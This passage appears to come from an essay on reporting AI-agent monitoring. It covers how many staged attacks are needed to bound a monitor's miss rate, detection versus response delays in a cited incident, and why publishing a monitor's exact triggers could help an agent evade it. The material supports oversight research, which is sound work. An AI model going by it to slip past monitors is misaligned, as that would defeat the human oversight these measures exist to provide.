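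The number of staged attacks matters too. A monitor that misses 3 percent of attacks still has about a 5 percent chance of catching 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). To rule out a miss rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the developer would need the monitor to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those in the test. The developer should therefore report results for obvious and well-hidden attacks separately and let outsiders design some of the attacks.

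Developers need to report more than one measure of delay because detecting a problem doesn't stop it. Rein links to an OpenAI account of an incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection was fast by ordinary measures, but an agent can do a great deal in two and a half hours. Developers should also publish their slowest cases, because a typical delay would hide rare long ones, such as the seven months before Anthropic found its January break-in.

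Companies have some reason to keep details secret, because a description of exactly what triggers a monitor could help an agent avoid it, just as knowledge of the Great Firewall's rules helped people get around them. Summary figures for coverage and delay reveal much less and would probably give competitors little help, which matters because companies often give competition as a reason for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers.

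An outside assessor can check confidential evidence without publishing all of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues that repeating such company-wide assessments is more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. A company's own agents may have been working for months before that release, and its monitoring can change several times between releases.
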